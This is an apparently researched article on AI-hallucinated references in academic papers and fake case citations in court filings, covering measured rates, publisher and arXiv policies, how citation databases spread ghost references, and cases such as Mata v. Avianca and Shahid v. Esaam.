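| The Decoder (GPTZero) | NeurIPS 2025 | Confirmed hallucination | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | No such work found by hand | At least 1.6% |
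| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Untraceable work, or real work with important details wrong | 1.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE TS 2026, a computing education conference | Search fails and a detail is demonstrably false | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | No such paper, or two key details wrong | 2.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | No such work, or authors substantially wrong | About 5% |

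The share of papers with a fake reference can also be much larger than the share of references that are fake. A typical language technology paper has about 40 references, so one fake in every thousand references could affect up to 4% of papers.

Counts based only on titles miss real works cited with the wrong authors, as CiteVerifier does. Zhao and colleagues consider such cases relatively minor and cite computer scientist Florian Tramèr's count of arXiv papers in support. This may become less true as more chatbots search the web, since models with search tools often get the details of real works wrong.

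### How publishers and arXiv respond

Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit by February 2026. The audit did not appear until May, and some of the papers were only weeks old, so the figure mainly shows that publishers had rarely found the fakes by themselves.

Editors disagree about how journals should respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two fakes are incidental to the findings. That could cover many of the affected papers, since 91% had no more than two. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University, who studies research integrity, thinks that even harmless fakes require a public correction. A public correction would also help anyone tracing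 a fake, because a journal that quietly replaces the reference removes the fake from the record.

Policies on submissions vary just as much. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws manuscripts with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis might only ask for a revision. Johnston bars the authors from resubmitting the work to her journal. ICLR, another AI conference, had GPTZero screen its 2026 submissions. The tool flagged references in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected those in which they found hallucinations, but wouldn't say how many.

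In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its main examples include hallucinated references and chatbot comments left in the text. Once the ban ends, authors can post a paper only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that one offence is enough, but that a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. Tay notes that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, made the announcement in a thread on X, not on a formal policy page. By July, CERN Courier (2026) was reporting that arXiv used a detection algorithm and took complaints from readers.

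The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. A fake reference often falls short of that. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, which a careless author could have copied without using AI, so they oppose automatic penalties. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Dietterich argues that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That argument holds up fairly well whoever invented the reference, since the authors evidently never opened the work they cited.

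A limit of two papers a month per author followed on 1 October, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report in *Nature*. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up.

The limit of two papers a month might reduce the number of fakes somewhat, though it is generous for a newcomer. On arXiv, senior authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, but they had largely caught up by 2025.

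### What the counts say about AI-written text

Fake references are more common in subfields where people use more AI. Zhao and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on a sample of 127,182 arXiv abstracts and found a correlation of 0.441 between a subfield's estimated AI use and its rate of hallucinated references. This supports their view that AI is behind much of the increase in fake references, and papers whose abstracts looked more AI-written also had more fakes. However, estimated AI use accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields (0.441² ≈ 0.19), so a subfield's rate of fake references is a poor measure of how much its authors use AI.

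The same number of fakes can result from very different amounts of AI use, because it depends on which model authors use and how carefully they check its output. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references and found that the share invented ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. If arXiv authors had all used DeepSeek and copied every suggestion without checking, the 0.39% rate would mean that AI had suggested 2.7% of all references. If they had all used Hunyuan, the figure would be 0.4%. If authors had caught nine out of ten fakes, those figures would be 27% and 4%.

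Direct estimates of AI-written text are much higher than the rates of fake references. Liang (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, estimated AI modification at up to 9% in mathematics papers and the *Nature* journals, which were among the less affected groups. The two measures use different units, but most AI-assisted writing evidently contains no fake references. An author who opens every cited work can have a chatbot draft the whole paper without including any.

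An invented reference can also wrongly suggest that AI wrote a paper's text. After GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS organisers suggested that some authors may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes and criticises their statement. People could have written every sentence of such a paper and chosen every source, so the reference would be evidence only that a model formatted the bibliography.

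Invented references are an even rarer marker when the AI tool searches for real papers. Tay checked 100 references from reports by two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found metadata errors but no invented works. Finding no fakes among 100 references is compatible with a fake rate of up to about 3%. That is far below the rate for the models Xu's team tested, but the sample is too small to show that these tools do better than the average arXiv paper.

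Tay describes one way such a tool can prevent invented references. The tool labels each paper it retrieves, and the model cites those labels as it writes. Ordinary code then checks every label against the list of retrieved papers and makes the model try again if one doesn't match. The code checks only that the paper is on the list, so the model can still misrepresent what the paper found. If authors switch to these tools, the number of fake references could fall while the amount of AI-written text keeps growing.

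## How an invented reference passes from one paper to the next

When a paper with a fake reference comes out, citation databases process the fake along with the real references. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes four steps. The database collects a defined set of works, mostly journal articles, and extracts the reference list from each one. It then tries to match every reference to a work it already holds, and totals the matches to produce citation counts.

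Matching references to papers is the hard step, because authors abbreviate journal titles differently, misspell names and leave out details. A strict matching rule misses some citations of real papers, while a loose one assigns citations to the wrong papers.

### Citation stubs

Google Scholar turns some references that match nothing in its index into citation stubs. A stub has "[CITATION]" in front of its title and usually no link to a full text. It has no abstract because Google Scholar never found the work. Its other details come from the papers that cite it, so they are often incomplete or wrong. Its citation count goes up whenever another paper includes the reference. Tay suspects that a reference has to appear in several papers before it gets a stub.

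Stubs also stand for real sources that Google Scholar doesn't index, such as print-only works. Tay's own blog posts on Medium have them. But a stub for a hard-to-find real work looks much like a stub for a fake, and a high citation count makes either look respectable.

In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 on AI in education and related subjects, and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. They note that even a researcher who looks up such a reference in Google Scholar may find the title there and conclude that the work exists, when Google Scholar has found only other papers that cite it.

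A fake reference can look real outside Google Scholar too. Some publishing platforms add a library link to each reference in a paper. According to Tay, a reader who clicks the link for a fake reference gets what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with an option to request the work from another library.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two open indexes, appear to show only references that match a work they already hold, so a fake gets no record of its own. Academic search tools such as Undermind and Consensus have begun to follow citations from one paper to the next. If they used an index full of stubs, which are records created from citations alone, they could pick up fakes and recommend them.

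The two open indexes can still match references too loosely. They may attach a fake reference with a slightly garbled title to a real paper, which then gains a false citation. This might be common, since many hallucinated references combine pieces of real ones.

Stubs are useful for tracing, though, because they let anyone see a list of papers that cite a nonexistent work. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to offer this. The commercial indexes Scopus and Web of Science let users search unmatched references, but only through rather obscure features. That is presumably how Harzing counted citations to Elsevier's phantom reference.

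### The paper that Williamson and Piattoeva never wrote

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, a journal editor who co-directs a research centre at the University of Edinburgh, was looking at a submission that cited a paper credited to him, "Education governance and datafication", from the *European Educational Research Journal*, 2021, volume 20, pages 279–296. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) says he never wrote the paper, although he has published in that journal and works on all three subjects in the title.

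He searched for the title on Google and found a different version, which listed Nelli Piattoeva as co-author and gave the source as *Education and Information Technologies*, 2022, volume 27, pages 3515–3531. Williamson has written with Piattoeva, but not for that journal, and they never wrote this paper either. The two references share only a title and an author, so neither looks like a simple copy of the other.

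This is the ghost reference that had 43 citations in Google Scholar when Tay examined it. He thought that four routes had probably contributed to the total:

- People found the stub in Google Scholar and cited it.
- People copied the reference from the list of a paper that already contained it.
- Chatbots found the reference on a web page and passed it on.
- Chatbots invented variants of the reference, and loose matching merged them into one record.

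The first three are all forms of copying, so they should leave most of the details unchanged. Separate inventions should differ in journal, year and page numbers, as Williamson's two versions do.

A reader compared the references in the citing papers and reported the results in a comment under Tay's post. By then Google Scholar listed 44 citing works, and the reader could check 41, which contained at least 30 different references. Nine were to nonexistent Routledge books, with various subtitles and years. Four were to supposed entries in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Education*, each with a different invented DOI. The reader thought that only three, which were identical, might be copies. They cited a nonexistent article in *Education and Information Technologies*, the journal named in the version Williamson had found on Google.

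If each work contained one such reference, at most 11 of the 41 references repeated another exactly. The stub's citation count therefore mostly reflects how many similar references Google Scholar had merged, and is a poor measure of how far any one of them had spread.

The count can also be out of date. One paper had dropped the fake reference in a revised arXiv version, but Google Scholar still listed the paper as citing it. Not all the citing works were obscure. They included a paper in IEEE Xplore, the digital library of a large engineering society, and an edited volume from CRC Press, an established academic publisher.

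### The doubtful early dates

Tay was reluctant to blame AI for the whole episode because Google Scholar dated two of the citing papers to 2019 and 2021, though he did not fully trust those dates. GPT-2 and GPT-3 existed by then, but few authors could have been using them to find references. He suggested human errors instead, such as misremembering a paper or combining two similar ones.

The reader's comment makes that explanation much weaker. All 41 works dated from 2024 or later, except one dated 31 December 2023, and almost all were from 2025. The journal's records for the "2021" paper indicate that its authors submitted it in 2025. The 2019 citation seems to have been to another work by one of the two authors. A 2019 paper could not have cited either of Williamson's versions anyway, because they are dated 2021 and 2022.

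This ghost reference is therefore poor evidence that people invent references without AI. Tay's broader point that ghost references are older than chatbots is still correct, because Elsevier's phantom reference had been cited more than 500 times by 2019.

### A closer study of the same phantom

A blog comment is weak evidence for all this, but a later study found a similar pattern in a larger sample. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* covers 137 papers found through Google and Google Scholar, and reports duplication in nearly 30% of cases. It concludes that the false references are predictable recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

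The duplicates could be copies, but AI systems could also have invented the same reference independently. In another part of the study, AI systems wrote ten essays on datafication and school governance. Most of the references were real or partly accurate, but 9.2% were hallucinated, and one of those exactly matched the most common version of the phantom.

If the phantom appeared in one essay out of ten, a rough estimate of $p$, the chance that a model produces it in answer to a comparable request, is 0.1. Finding that exact version in two papers would then favour copying over separate invention by only about 10 to 1. But with only ten essays, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the true ratio could be anywhere between roughly 2 to 1 and 400 to 1.

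A system with web access could also have found the phantom reference online, in which case the essay would show a machine copying the reference rather than inventing it. Repeating the test with search switched off would help rule this out, as long as the model's training data came from before the phantom began to spread.

The study also includes ChatGPT's responses to questions about how it produces citations. According to those responses, without verification the model reconstructs plausible references from learned patterns. This agrees with the other evidence about hallucination but adds little, because a model's description of its own workings may be as unreliable as its references.

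Rolling Stone reports that a university teacher named Heiss looked up bogus sources from students' papers in Google Scholar and found dozens of published articles that relied on slight variations of the same made-up studies. One would expect such variation if many authors had asked chatbots similar questions, though it looks like copying at first. The students' references may well have come from the same models rather than from the published articles.

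### Wrong titles that spread without AI

The clearest cases of onward copying involve errors in citing real works. One is the invalid reference that Xu and colleagues found in 16 papers, which cites "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" from ICLR 2020. The real ICLR 2020 paper is called "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Google Scholar showed 220 citations to the wrong title.

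Xu and colleagues looked for the source of the mistake and found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review, returned the wrong title. They say only that this may be the source, but the explanation is convincing, because authors who had never seen one another's papers could all have clicked the same button. In that case the common source of the 16 papers is a web page, and finding the first paper to make the mistake would not show where the others got it.

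The team lists nine other titles that recur across papers.

| Title as cited | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matrix game | 7 |
| Towards private synthetic text generation | 5 |
| Turing: Composable inference for probabilistic programming | 3 |
| DeepIP: Deep neural network intellectual property protection with passports | 3 |
| A multi-illumination dataset of indoor object appearance | 3 |
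| On the systematic fitting of frequency curves | 3 |
| Keeping neural networks simple by minimising the description length of the weights | 3 |
| Algorithm CNNEIM-A and its mean complexity | 3 |
| Truncated horizon policy search: Deep combination of reinforcement and imitation | 2 |

Several of these also seem to be real works under slightly wrong titles. The title about description length is almost identical to that of a well-known 1993 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp. The reference at the top of the table may be correct. The Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published an article with exactly that title in 1962, and game theorists have long cited it. A database search can miss articles in old Soviet journals.

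The ten titles, including AugMix, account for 48 of the 739 invalid references that the team confirmed. Excluding the first appearance of each title leaves 38 repeats, or about 5% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the list covers only the most frequent repeats, but most of the invalid references in these conference papers probably appeared only once.

Xu and colleagues also traced one error from paper to paper. A paper at a leading conference cited a real work with incorrect details, and later papers reproduced them. Their best candidate for an invented reference that was copied is the article on thermal maps and computer chips, which exists only as a stub. But the same group of researchers kept citing it, so they may have been reusing their own reference list.

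### Where authors get their references

The same team surveyed researchers about their habits and received 97 responses, discarding three that contradicted themselves. When preparing references, 72.6% of respondents used Google Scholar's "Cite" button, 17.9% exported them from publishers' sites, and only 4.8% copied them from other papers. References from any of these sources usually come in BibTeX, a format that lets software build the reference list, and 41.5% of respondents admitted to pasting them in without checking.

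This differs greatly from an earlier finding that Xu and colleagues cite. Before chatbots, Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that authors took most citations from other papers' reference lists. The change would make sense, since clicking a button is easier than retyping a reference. It also affects tracing, because when most authors use the same few websites, a shared error is more likely to come from a faulty database record than from copying between two papers. An author who exports a reference from a stub would get a neatly formatted citation to a work that might not exist.

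The survey has obvious weaknesses. People may be unwilling to admit that they copy from other papers, and those who chose to answer may care more about references than most. Also, 86.7% said they verify references, which seems inconsistent with the other answers, and the team takes this as a sign that some respondents overstated their diligence.

Of the respondents who used AI tools, 17.3% said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Such admissions probably understate the problem. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. An invented reference that the author misses therefore has a good chance of reaching print, where others can copy it.

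### When a chatbot confirms a fake

An author who does doubt a reference may ask a chatbot whether it is real. If the chatbot searches the web, it may find the title in another paper's reference list and treat that as evidence that the work exists. The reassured author keeps the reference, and the new paper becomes another page that later searches can find. Tay compares this loop to citogenesis.

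Google Scholar blocks most automated access, so a chatbot usually can't read the stub. It is more likely to find the fake on a journal's website. In Tay's test, the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, found it this way and wrongly confirmed that the Williamson and Piattoeva paper was real. The paid version sometimes did better because it found Williamson and Piattoeva's Bluesky post about the fake.

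Tay's test shows that a chatbot can wrongly confirm a fake, but not how often authors ask for such confirmation or keep a reference because of it. The test also used a fake that its supposed authors had publicly disowned, and most fakes have no such post for a chatbot to find. Even the paid version might therefore confirm a less famous fake, unless it treated the article's absence as a warning sign.

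Tay suggests that a chatbot with access to databases such as Crossref and PubMed might check references more as a librarian does, though he is unsure whether models can learn to do this. The check needs to look for a record of the work that does not come from somebody else's citation of it.

### Reviews and clinical guidelines

Copying would matter most in medicine, where guideline committees rely on review articles that summarise many studies. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that review articles in the *Lancet* audit had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. If that rate is per paper, longer reference lists could explain part of the difference.

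The warning about guidelines is reasonable, but The Decoder gives no example of a guideline that took a fabricated reference from a review, or of a treatment decision that depended on one. The audit also found two authors who appeared on eleven papers in the same surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references between them on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. The researchers saw this as a sign of a paper mill, and these papers would be a good place to start looking for copies. If any of the 15 references were identical, they might have come from a shared file.

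Little research has measured how often papers copy AI-invented references from one another. The study of the Williamson phantom comes closest, but it follows a single title and cannot fully separate copies from cases where AI invented the same title again. The main count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* does not help measure this copying, because it classifies a title as real once several papers have cited it.

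A better study would start with a large set of fake references from papers whose authors had admitted using a chatbot. It would search for each one in later papers, compare the secondary details, and ask the original model the same questions many times to see how often it produced the same reference. Even this study would miss some of the damage in medicine. A guideline committee might accept a false claim from a review and cite only the review, so the claim would reach the guideline without the fake reference that could have exposed it.

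## Fake case law in briefs, opposing papers and judgments

Court papers leave a much better record of how an invented citation got there than journal articles, which rarely have any. Lawyers sign what they file, the clerk dates and numbers each document, and outsiders can read many of the files. The other side is usually paying a lawyer to find faults in them. If nobody can find a cited case, the judge can order the lawyer who cited it to produce a copy, and then question that lawyer under oath.

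Fake citations help trace AI-generated text only if somebody checks them. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, and a dispute may settle before the judge reads the brief closely. A signature can also mislead, because the person who signed a document may not have written it.

### From chatbot to sanction in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight, according to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). The airline asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for decisions that would help, and it invented several. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document that cited them.

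According to Midpage's case summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, LoDuca filed the document on 1 March 2023. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find several of the cases, and on 11 and 12 April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies.

On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit with excerpts from all but one of the decisions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated fakes, ChatGPT had generated the excerpts too. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* excerpt "gibberish". The excerpt cited and quoted other cases that did not exist, along with real ones that did not support its argument.

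This second batch of inventions is more useful for tracing than the name alone, because two unconnected people would be very unlikely to receive the same paragraphs of gibberish with the same fake citations.

The lawyers admitted ChatGPT's role only after Castel ordered them to explain why he should not punish them. In the part of his decision reprinted on Reason magazine's legal blog, Castel found that Schwartz had written the April affidavit. LoDuca had signed it under oath without having seen a draft, so anyone relying on the signatures would have blamed the wrong lawyer.

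On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) adds that they had to write to each judge named as an author of the six fake opinions. The whole sequence took less than four months.

### An invented case in a judge's order

A trial judge in Georgia relied on two fake cases, whereas Castel had relied on none. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, meaning he placed a public notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, saying she had moved to Texas and Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

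Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed this in a response that cited seven cases, none of which seem to exist. The judge sided with Esaam in an order that cited two of the seven. Watkins (2025) notes in the appeals court's opinion, *Shahid v. Esaam*, that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, so a judge can sign an order containing a lawyer's citations that nobody else has looked up.

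Shahid pointed out the two fakes when she appealed. Lynch's brief ignored the point and added eleven more bad citations.

| Document | Cases cited | Did not exist | Real but irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch's response to the petition | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Trial court's order | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lynch's appeal brief | 15 | 7 | 4 |

One of the invented cases in the brief, *Johnson v. Johnson*, was cited to support a request for legal fees for the appeal. The brief presented it as a 2009 decision of the Georgia Supreme Court, but that court has repeatedly held that the statute Lynch cited does not allow such fees. On 30 June 2025 the appeals court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could.

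Lynch's response and the order that she apparently drafted cite the same two fake cases, and by far the best explanation is that they were copied from one to the other. But the appeals court made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases in the order, because it cannot take evidence on disputed facts. It also had no information about why the brief cited nonexistent cases, and could only speculate that AI had written it.

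The brief and the response each cite seven invented cases, and none appears in both. If Lynch had kept a file of cases, the two documents would probably share some. A chatbot that gave her new answers for each document would explain the difference, and would fit the tests in which most invented titles rarely recurred. However, the documents argued partly different points, so she may have needed different cases anyway.

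Most of these names would be hard to trace further. The two sides in a divorce usually share a surname, so an invented *Brown v. Brown* looks like many real cases. Lynch's response cited a fake *Reynolds v. Reynolds* from 2008, while Shahid relied on a real *Reynolds v. Reynolds* from 2015. Anyone searching for the fake one would also need its year, volume and page number.

Eleven days after the ruling, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, addressed the route these fakes had taken by setting rules for certifying the citations in proposed orders as well as in briefs (Schwall, 2025, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

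### Errors that began in judges' chambers

Judges' own staff can introduce fakes too. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports that in 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained misquotes and referred to parties who were not in the cases. Litigants had pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

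Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation, and they replied in October. Bloomberg Law's *Judges called out for nonfactual rulings admit to use of AI* reports that a law school intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, and that the resulting order contained nonexistent quotations. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an opinion. Both decisions went out without the usual review in chambers, according to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet.

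Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, had already inferred this from the kind of error. In ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, she says she is "almost certain" that AI was responsible, because she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case. If judges' orders almost never contained fake cases before chatbots, a fake case in an order is much stronger evidence of AI than a fake reference in scholarship, where ghost references existed before chatbots.

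Withdrawing the orders stopped people from relying on them but made the errors harder to study. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that Grassley asked the judges to put the original orders back on the docket, the court's list of filings, to preserve the history. If a lawyer had already copied a false quotation from one of the orders into another case, anyone tracing it would need the original text.

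### New fakes after a warning

In June 2025 Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue, one of several online sellers that a toy company had sued in New York. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another of the sellers, emailed him about its citations. According to Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, at least 13 of the cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the quotes Feldman attributed to them. Both sellers wanted the lawsuit dismissed, so MacMull had little to gain by exposing the brief. He told Feldman that his ethical duties would require him to report it.

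Feldman replied that some of the citations came from a collection of cases he had gathered partly in December 2024. He said he could no longer verify them because he had given up his subscription to a legal database. Failla calls this a convoluted excuse. If it was true, though, some of the fakes had been in his private file for about six months, and the date of the brief would be a poor guide to which model invented them.

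In July, when Failla ordered him to explain himself, Feldman contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata* and quoted a passage that he attributed to Castel's decision. The passage does not appear in the decision. A Google search found it in an October 2023 article on a law firm's website, which recapped a lawyer's analysis of *Mata*. A person had probably written the passage, so the false part was the attribution to Castel. The search led straight to the source because the passage was long and unusual, but it could not show whether Feldman had copied the words himself or received them from an AI tool that had found the article.

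In August, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC*, and MacMull caught this one too. The volume and page number lead to an unrelated criminal appeal, and the citation for the lower court's decision leads to a dispute over a rule about pet stores. Feldman had meant to cite a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited correctly before. To prove that his citation existed, he sent Failla a Google Scholar screenshot of *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*, a real case with a different citation and no connection to the point he was arguing. The fake looks like another "Frankenstein" citation, and its close match to a real case name made it easy to defend.

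Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* counts three filings with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotes. On 5 February 2026, Judge Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. Reason's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy now would be to sue its lawyer, Feldman, for malpractice.

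The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a brief and that a law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven more quotes that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

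Claude may have invented those seven while correcting the others, or the clerk may have missed them in the first draft. Finding out would require comparing the two drafts, and presumably only the second is in the court's file.

A correction can also remove the marker but leave the false claim in place. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which someone deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that went with them. The court called this a cover-up. Anyone who later searched for the fake case names would have missed those statements.

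### Inferring AI use without an admission

Feldman's writing style was one reason Failla suspected AI. His June brief began with a three-page introduction, followed by a preliminary statement that largely repeated it. His July response compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and quoted Ray Bradbury at length. Three days later he filed a letter whose first paragraph was a nine-line run-on sentence.

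That contrast is better evidence than the flowery prose alone, because it compares Feldman's writing with other writing of his. Still, it only suggests that he had help, possibly from a person. The passage about scribes also includes a badly garbled clause, so he probably edited it himself. The nonexistent cases make AI the most likely explanation.

In *Shahid*, the appeals court noted that 73% of the citations in Lynch's brief were bad and said this was consistent with the use of a general-purpose language model. It cited research in which such models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The similarity between the two figures is very weak evidence that Lynch used one. The research tested older models, including ChatGPT 3.5, and measured wrong answers to legal questions. Lynch's 73% represents eleven citations that were fictitious or irrelevant, four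 of them to real cases. Her fourteen nonexistent cases across two documents are much better evidence, since few people would take the trouble or risk of inventing so many themselves.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has been collecting these decisions since April 2023. His page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. In June, The Straits Times put his total at 1,600 from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. By 10 October, according to Vaquill AI, it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. The database therefore grew by about five decisions a day between 17 May and 10 October, though some of the additions may be older decisions that readers reported late.

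Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. He counts decisions, so *Mata* appears once, although its entry lists ten fabricated cases. Many entries involve no punishment. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 American entries that involved lawyers.

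Those entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that publicity about *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he calls that assumption naive. Another 885 American entries involve people who represented themselves.

Part of the increase may come from more opponents checking citations and more judges writing about what they find. The database covers only fakes that somebody caught and a court reported, so its count is a minimum. It can't show what share of filings contain a fake, because nobody knows how many fakes went unnoticed.

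It is also a poor source for comparing models. Only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers name a tool, and about 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model. ChatGPT's lead could just reflect how many people use it. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. These products search real case law but still hallucinate, at rates of 17–33% according to research cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

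Other counts follow different rules. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while the two main American legal databases, Lexis and Westlaw, had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions respectively. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in late October, including suspected ones, while Charlotin had 59 in June.

In a recent British case, a senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the reference is understood to have come from an AI response generated during an internet search. If that is right, a lawyer can put an AI system's invention before a court without opening a chatbot.

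### When the same fake case appears twice

Some of Charlotin's entries name the fake cases, so a researcher could search them for a name that recurs in unrelated disputes. *Varghese* is the obvious name to try, because Castel printed it in his decision. UNC Law Library found that only one other court had cited it in nearly three years. That was the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 decision in which it disciplined a lawyer and described the danger of invented cases. Other courts had cited *Mata* itself more than 260 times over the same period.

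This suggests that judges are not mistaking *Varghese* for a real case. Lawyers still might be, since they could cite it in a brief without any judge mentioning it in a decision.

If a new brief cited *Varghese*, the name alone would reveal little about where the citation came from, because the case is now so famous. Any sentences the brief shared with the fake opinion would almost certainly have come, directly or indirectly, from the text that LoDuca filed. If the brief gave the same name but a different court, year and ruling, the citation would look more like a new invention or a model's inaccurate reproduction of the old one.

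Two briefs that cite *Johnson v. Johnson* aren't necessarily connected, since a chatbot might well produce that name for anyone who asks about divorce in Georgia. If both also placed the case at page 408 of volume 285, copying would be much more plausible, mainly because of the page number.

### Printing a fake or withholding it

People can search for a recurring fake only if a public document contains it. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his decision, with a do-not-cite watermark. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded the text like any other case law and linked the citations in it, with some links leading to other fake cases. Both replaced the text with an image within a few days.

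Both databases now put a warning on decisions that discuss suspected fake citations, and they try not to link the fakes. Occasionally they have linked one to the real case with the same volume and page number, which could make the fake look like a mistake in the case name.

The warnings also help researchers find these decisions, but not reliably. Westlaw changed its wording in spring 2026, which broke the library blog author's search alert. Soon afterwards, Lexis began introducing a new warning whose text was not yet searchable. Lexis plans to add the type of error in each decision, such as a fictional case or a made-up quote from a real one. This would be very useful for tracing, since the two need different searches.

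In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia*, the Federal Court of Australia removed a fake case's name and citation from its published reasons so that AI systems with access to the reasons would not spread the false information (Rofe, Hespe and Kennett, 2025). Gaye Luck, who was in a dispute over her mobility allowance and pension, had asked two of the three judges hearing her appeal to step aside. She cited a case in which one of them, Justice Rofe, had supposedly refused to do so. The judges found that the case did not exist and that its citation belonged to a matter in which Rofe had no part. They thought a language model might have invented the case.

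This prevents a chatbot from finding the fake case in the judgment, and a future model from learning it there. The original model could still invent the same case for the next person who asks about Rofe, and the next court could not tell from the judgment that the fake was the same. Outsiders also have to trust the judges that the case does not exist, although Rofe was as well placed to know as Cabanac was with his own paper.

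The court in *Luck* was probably right to withhold the fake, because it contained a false claim about a living judge's conduct, and printing it in an official judgment could have helped that claim spread. An invented divorce precedent does much less harm to any one person, and the appendix to *Shahid*, which lists Lynch's fakes with their citations, lets other lawyers in Georgia recognise them.

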